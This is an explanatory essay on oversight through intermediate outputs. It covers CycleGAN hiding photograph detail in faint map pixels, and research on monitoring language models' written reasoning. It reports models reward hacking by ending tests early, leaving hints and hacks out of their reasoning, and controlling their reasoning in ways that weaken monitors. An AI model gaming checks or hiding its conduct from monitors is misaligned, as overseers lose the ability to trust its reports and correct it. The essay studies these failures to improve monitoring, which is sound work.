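For the same reason, engineers cannot use generated video to certify a policy as safe. Suppose a policy completes 300 independent generated runs without a failure. If the video always showed the correct outcome, engineers could be about 95% confident that the real failure rate was below 1%. If the world model shows a share *h* of real failures as successes, the limit rises to 1% / (1 − *h*). The limit is still only about 1.1% if the model misses one failure in twelve, as DreamTrue did. But if it misses every failure caused by moving the basket, the 300 runs put no limit on the rate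 of those failures. Engineers have to move the basket and run the real robot to find out how many of them the model misses.

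## Checks on an intermediate product: a translated map and written reasoning

People sometimes check a system by reading something it produces before its final output. A network that turns an aerial photograph into a street map and back produces a map in between, and a language model may write pages of reasoning before it answers. Reading this intermediate product is a good check only if the rest of the system depends on what people can see in it. In the first case below, the maps contained a great deal of information that people could not see. In the second, training made a language model leave things out of its written reasoning.

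### A map that stores a photograph

CycleGAN is a 2017 method for translating images of one kind into another without training on matched pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph *x* into a map F(x), and another, G, turns a map *y* into a photograph G(y).

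Training makes two demands. The map has to look like a real map, so a further network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish generated maps from real ones, and F learns to produce maps that pass. The photograph also has to be recoverable from the map. Training therefore penalises the difference between the original photograph and the one that G reconstructs, and does the same for maps that go through a photograph and back:

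‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖.

F was meant to record the photograph's contents in visible features of the map. But a street map leaves out the colour of roofs and the positions of trees, so a huge number of photographs share the same correct map. A correct map that hides no information therefore cannot meet the second demand.

Suppose half of all grey roofs have a pattern of dark dots, and an ordinary map shows every such roof as solid grey. Count a dot's darkness as 1 and a plain roof's as 0. G receives the same input for both kinds of roof, so it has to draw the same darkness, *c*, in both. Its average error where the dots might be is

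½(1 − c) + ½c = ½,

whatever value of *c* it picks. Now suppose F draws the roofs with dots one brightness level darker, out of 256 levels. G can tell the roofs apart, and its error can fall to zero. If the discriminator does not pick up the change, it costs F nothing, so training favours the hidden mark.

The map has plenty of room for such marks. At 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, it has 196,608 values. Each value can store one bit by being raised one level or left alone, which gives about 25 kilobytes in total, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

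Chu and colleagues noticed the effect in a photograph that was not in the training data. It showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey in the generated map, yet G restored the dots perfectly. The same happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of images.

### Exposing the hidden signal

When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of a generated map, fine variation appeared in areas that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way lacked this extra signal. The discriminator could in principle have learned to detect the signal, but evidently did not learn to do so well enough to prevent it.

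To find out how much G relied on the signal, they added random noise to generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed. Noise too faint for people to see, with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, was enough to bring the change close to its maximum. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

They then smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together. Once the smoothing extended over about two pixels, the noise had little effect. The visible streets and parks are also broad areas of colour, so most of the information about the photograph must lie in the faint pixel-to-pixel variation. Someone could therefore read the map perfectly and still know little about what G would produce from it.

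Chu and colleagues also altered the maps in a more controlled way. They edited a tree into two copies of a photograph of a grass field, at a different place in each. They recorded how each edit changed the generated map and added both changes to the original map. G then drew both trees. The change for a single tree extended far beyond the tree's position, but G could still draw the tree when they removed the distant part of the change. When they added the change to the map of a different place, G did not reliably draw a tree.

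They could also choose a photograph and adjust almost any map, too faintly for people to see, until G produced that photograph. The necessary adjustment shrank as training went on. F had learned to write the signal, and G had become more sensitive to it.

Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, so that F would be less likely to hide them. This would make the visible map cleaner, but the reconstruction would still depend on something other than the streets. They also thought preventing the hiding altogether might force the networks to learn more meaningful correspondences. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a scheme that uses the effect deliberately, with CycleGAN carrying secret data.

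### Written reasoning as an overseer's view

A reasoning model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Developers commonly have a second language model read this text, along with the first model's actions, to look for signs of misbehaviour. They use *monitorability* to mean how well the second model can identify what the first is doing.

Written reasoning can reveal what the actions leave unclear. In OpenAI research from 2025, one of a model's tricks was to end a program's tests early so that its work appeared to pass. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only the actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. The monitor can be less capable than the model it reads. The research paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model.

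But a model can be influenced by something and not mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but not the hint that had changed it.

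### A penalty in the wrong place

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

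The three published figures measure different things.

| What Google measured | Change over the run | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% | their frequency at the start |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | up 26% | their level at the start |
| Hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% | all hacks at that stage |

Google does not give a count of hacks, but the total appears to have risen, based on the second row. If it rose by the same 26%, say from 100 to 126, then silent hacks rose from 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%.

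The model's use of hacking terms fell by 61%, much more than the number of hacks it mentioned, perhaps because it discussed each one more briefly. If the number of mentioned hacks had also fallen by 61% while the share of hacks it didn't mention rose to 36.4%, the total would have fallen by nearly half, and the solutions show no such fall. Anyone who used those terms to track hacking would have seen a large improvement in a model that was probably getting worse.

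In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the amount of text about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in the earlier run, though it comes from one pair of small runs. Dragan and Popa present the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Why the silent hacks spread

The rule that multiplies an outcome's starting probability by e^(score/β) shows how this can happen. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are hacks, and the model leaves one hack in ten unmentioned. Honest attempts score 0.5 on average. An unmentioned hack scores 1, and a mentioned hack scores 0.4 after a penalty of 0.6.

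| Outcome | Start | No penalty, β = 0.5 | Penalty, β = 0.5 | Penalty, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 70.0% | 46.2% | 69.8% | 63.5% |
| Hack, mentioned | 27.0% | 48.4% | 22.0% | 16.4% |
| Hack, not mentioned | 3.0% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 20.1% |

With β = 0.5, the penalty keeps hacks at about 30% of attempts, when they would otherwise have risen to 54%. But it also makes silent hacks more common, and with stronger training (β = 0.25) silent hacks outnumber the ones the model mentions. By then hacking overall is rising again, but a person reading the reasoning sees less and less of it. For that reader, this is deceptive inflation, as with the software assistant that hid its errors.

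OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward can produce more capable and better-behaved agents when training pressure is light. This is the strongest argument for training on what the overseer reads. Naru News reports that when OpenAI penalised another model for its reasoning, the model used tricks less often but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned them in the text. An engineer who wants the benefit has to end this training before the text stops revealing such tricks, and can't tell from the text alone when that will happen.

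Reasoning can also fail to match behaviour when nobody has penalised it for mentioning hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models learned to hack their tasks. When the researchers included the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This may be because the starting model seldom writes about hacking, so ordinary-looking reasoning incurs a smaller penalty. Training may also change the text for reasons unrelated to hacking, as when self-distillation removed words expressing uncertainty.

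Training on reasoning can make it more open. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* summarises a method that cut undetected reward hacking from 88% to 6% by teaching models to acknowledge the hacks in their reasoning. This training encourages such admissions, whereas Google's accidental penalty discouraged them. The result is evidence against a rule that developers should never train on reasoning, but it does not show that a model would keep admitting hacks if doing so later reduced its reward.

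### When a task needs the writing

Written reasoning is most informative when the model cannot do the task without it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, recall that when their team at Google DeepMind began this work, the common view was that written reasoning was unfaithful and so useless. They accept that it is often unfaithful, but say that this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. Many of the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour would take difficult reasoning, which the model would have to do in the text. They report that their team's experiments supported this argument.

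The argument rests on how language models compute. A standard model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before producing each word. Suppose it has 60 layers and each does one step. If the model answers at once, it can carry out at most 60 steps in a row before the first word of the answer. If it writes 1,000 words first, it can carry out up to 60,000, but any chain of more than 60 steps has to pass through words that somebody can read. Shah and Farquhar's team call the length of the longest hidden chain *opaque serial depth* and use it to judge how well the argument applies to new designs. A design that runs the same layers several times before each word has a longer hidden chain.

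The hint experiment fits this account. Copying an answer from a hint takes hardly any work, so the model could do it without writing about it. The result is therefore weak evidence about a plan with many difficult steps.

CycleGAN, however, shows a gap in the argument. G received only the map, so every detail in the reconstructed photograph that G could not guess had to be in the map, but people could not read those details. Shah and Farquhar likewise note that, for language models, the argument shows that relevant information must exist in the reasoning, not that anyone can understand it. They are optimistic because models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so tend to reason in ordinary language. By contrast, little in CycleGAN's training favored recording roof dots in a form people could read.

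Even when the text is readable, the argument applies only to behaviour that needs a lot of reasoning, and a reward hack can be easier than the honest solution. An agent that can stop the tests early may not have to work anything out first. A monitor could then find a clear and useful account of the difficult parts of the job but nothing about the shortcut.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) turns these limits into two requirements for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would have to show that the model has no dangerous abilities when it works without written reasoning, and that monitoring can detect any dangerous ability that the reasoning makes possible. A model like CycleGAN would fail the second requirement, and a model that could do serious harm without written reasoning would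 fail the first, even if the reasoning it did write was honest.

The two failures also call for different tests. Chu and colleagues disturbed the part of the map that people could not see, and the reconstruction collapsed. A comparable test for reasoning would reword the text without changing its meaning and check whether the model still reached the same answer. If the answer got worse, something other than the ordinary meaning of the words had affected it. But this test would not reveal a silent hack, because the text does not mention it. Google had to compare the reasoning with the solutions to find those hacks.

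### Whether models still need to write

The argument from necessity gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also performed better without written reasoning, as did models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

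An earlier OpenAI study was more reassuring. It found that reasoning models struggled to control their written reasoning, even after being told that somebody was monitoring it. Larger models had more control, but longer reasoning and further training after the initial stage reduced it. The later study found that some of that further training can increase control, so the earlier result does not guarantee much about newer models.

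GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the change in a leading model. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes it as much better than its predecessor at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes. OpenAI attributes this to greater capability and denies that the model's design or direct pressure on its reasoning caused it. If that is right, a developer can follow Google's rule against penalising the reasoning and still lose much of what the reasoning reveals about the model.

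The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. One exception is the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, which, according to Cheng, controls its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

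### The value of an imperfect view

The reasoning is still worth reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that every known method of oversight misses some misbehaviour, and recommends reading the reasoning alongside other methods. Even at the end of Google's accidental run, the model still mentioned 63.6% of its hacks, so a monitor that recognised every mention would have caught that share.

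An incomplete view can give an accurate total if people know how much it misses. At the start of Google's run, the reasoning mentioned 88.8% of hacks. If a monitor found 888 mentions, an engineer could divide by 0.888 and correctly estimate 1,000 hacks. By the end, 1,000 hacks would produce only 636 mentions. The same correction would give 716, so the engineer would think hacking had fallen by more than a quarter when it had not changed.

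The strongest practical reason for keeping the reasoning out of the reward is that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor changes how often the monitor misses things. If the monitor is only used to watch, its miss rate may be fairly stable, and people can measure it from time to time. The results for Astra suggest that the rate can also change between models without such training, so developers need to measure it again for each one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by roughly forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, makes a similar request (TNW, 2026). It recommends that developers publish standard tests of monitorability, including the tests' limitations, and consider the results before training or releasing a model.

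Measuring how many hacks a check on the written reasoning misses requires evidence from outside the text. Google used features of the finished solutions. The model's internal activity is another source. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal there that accompanies reward hacking, along with probes that detect it. Such a probe could flag a hack that the reasoning leaves out. Like the reasoning, though, the probe's output would have to be kept out of the reward, because training would otherwise favour hacks that the probe misses.

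Shah and Farquhar's team is also preparing for models whose reasoning people can no longer rely on. They expect to work next on *AI control*, which aims to keep a system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Part of that work is building monitors into the agents Google uses internally.
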